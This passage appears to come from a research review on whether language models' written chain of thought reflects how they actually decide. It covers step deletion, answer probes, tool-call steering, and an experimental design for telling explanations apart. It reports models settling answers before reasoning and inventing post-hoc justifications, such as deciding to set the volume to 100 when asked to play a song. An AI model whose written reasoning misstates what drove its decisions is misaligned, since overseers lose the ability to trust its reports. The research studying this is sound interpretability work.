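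The remaining steps are sufficient in that the model can usually answer from them and the question, but this doesn't show that the original run didn't use the deleted steps. Suppose the pens problem asks for the change from 20 dollars, and the model writes "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" followed by "4 groups cost 8 dollars". Deleting the first step does no harm, because the second still contains the 4 that the model got from it. A saved activation carries the results of earlier parts of the network in the same way.

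Deleting only the second step may do no harm either, because the model can multiply 4 by 2 without writing it down. But the model may fail if both steps are deleted. In that case, whichever step the researcher deletes first will look removable and the other will look important, even if the original run used both.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a step was important or removable, using activations from that step. The probes were at least 80% accurate, although the model had not yet written any later steps that could influence those activations. Gemini was at most 60% accurate when making the same prediction from the text. The labels came from the deletion procedure, so the probes predict which steps the model can do without, not necessarily which steps it used.

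### Answers that exist before the reasoning does

Written reasoning may also continue after a disturbance because the answer no longer depends on that reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in a chain of thought, they used a probe to predict the final answer and, separately, interrupted the model to make it answer.

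On MMLU questions, both methods often identified the final answer near the beginning of the reasoning, well before it was apparent from the text. On much harder science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

Vitenko found a similar split between easy and hard problems. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer was already right before 42.6% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and it stayed the same after the check in 97% of those cases. Steering the model away from doubt removed 45.8% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 points. On competition problems, the same steering lowered accuracy by 3–7 points, so some of those checks were useful.

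In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. They trained probes to predict this decision from activations in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, the probes scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions got worse early in the reasoning and then recovered. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

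A high probe score doesn't prove that the model has already decided. If someone asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, the prompt itself makes a tool call unlikely, and the probe may be detecting that mismatch. The researchers therefore perturbed the signal by adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations during the run. They computed this direction as the average activation before cases with a tool call minus the average before cases without one.

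At the strongest setting, subtracting the signal prevented 11–58% of tool calls, depending on the model and benchmark. Adding it produced a call in 21–79% of cases where the model hadn't made one. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. The signal is therefore often sufficient to change the decision, though many decisions did not change.

The written reasoning changed too. In Qwen on one benchmark, subtracting the direction increased its average length from 537 to 741 tokens when the decision changed, and from 208 to 477 when it didn't. When the researchers added the direction, the model often invented a reason for the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, it concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

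Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice before they reason and then use the reasoning to justify it. However, they steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the signal that existed before the reasoning. In Qwen, adding the direction also changed more decisions when the model reasoned first, 62% compared with 29% without written reasoning on the same benchmark. If the choice had already been fixed, we would not expect the reasoning to make this much difference.

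### Telling the explanations apart

If a model's answer stays the same after a signal is removed, the model may never have used that signal, or another signal may have replaced it. The model may also have settled on the answer before the disturbance, or rebuilt the signal at a later token. To test these last two possibilities, the experimenter can start by making the model answer just before the disturbance, then let it continue while erasing the same signal at every later token.

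| Explanation | Answer just before the disturbance | Answer if the signal is erased at every later token | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused | wrong | right | no other activation or written step takes over |
| replaced | wrong | right | removing the substitute as well breaks the answer |
| rebuilt | wrong | wrong | after a single erasure, the signal returns before the answer |
| already fixed | right | right | changing the earlier activations that hold the answer changes the final answer |

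Repeated erasure can damage the model in general, so this test needs a matched control. An early right answer isn't conclusive either, because the model may work it out again from the later steps. The last row therefore requires an edit to the earlier activations.

If the model rebuilt the signal, a second experiment can show whether the words or the cached activations brought it back. One run would keep the disturbance but force the model to write the original words. The other would remove the disturbance and give the model the words it wrote while disturbed. McKenzie and colleagues did the second when they copied off-topic openings into an unsteered run.

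The same approach would clarify the tool-use result. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched activations only while a model read the prompt, then let it write the whole response without further edits. If researchers did this with the tool-use signal and the decision changed, they would know that an edit made before the reasoning was enough to change it. They could then repeat the edit while forcing the model to write its original reasoning. If the decision no longer changed, the edit must have worked through what the model wrote.
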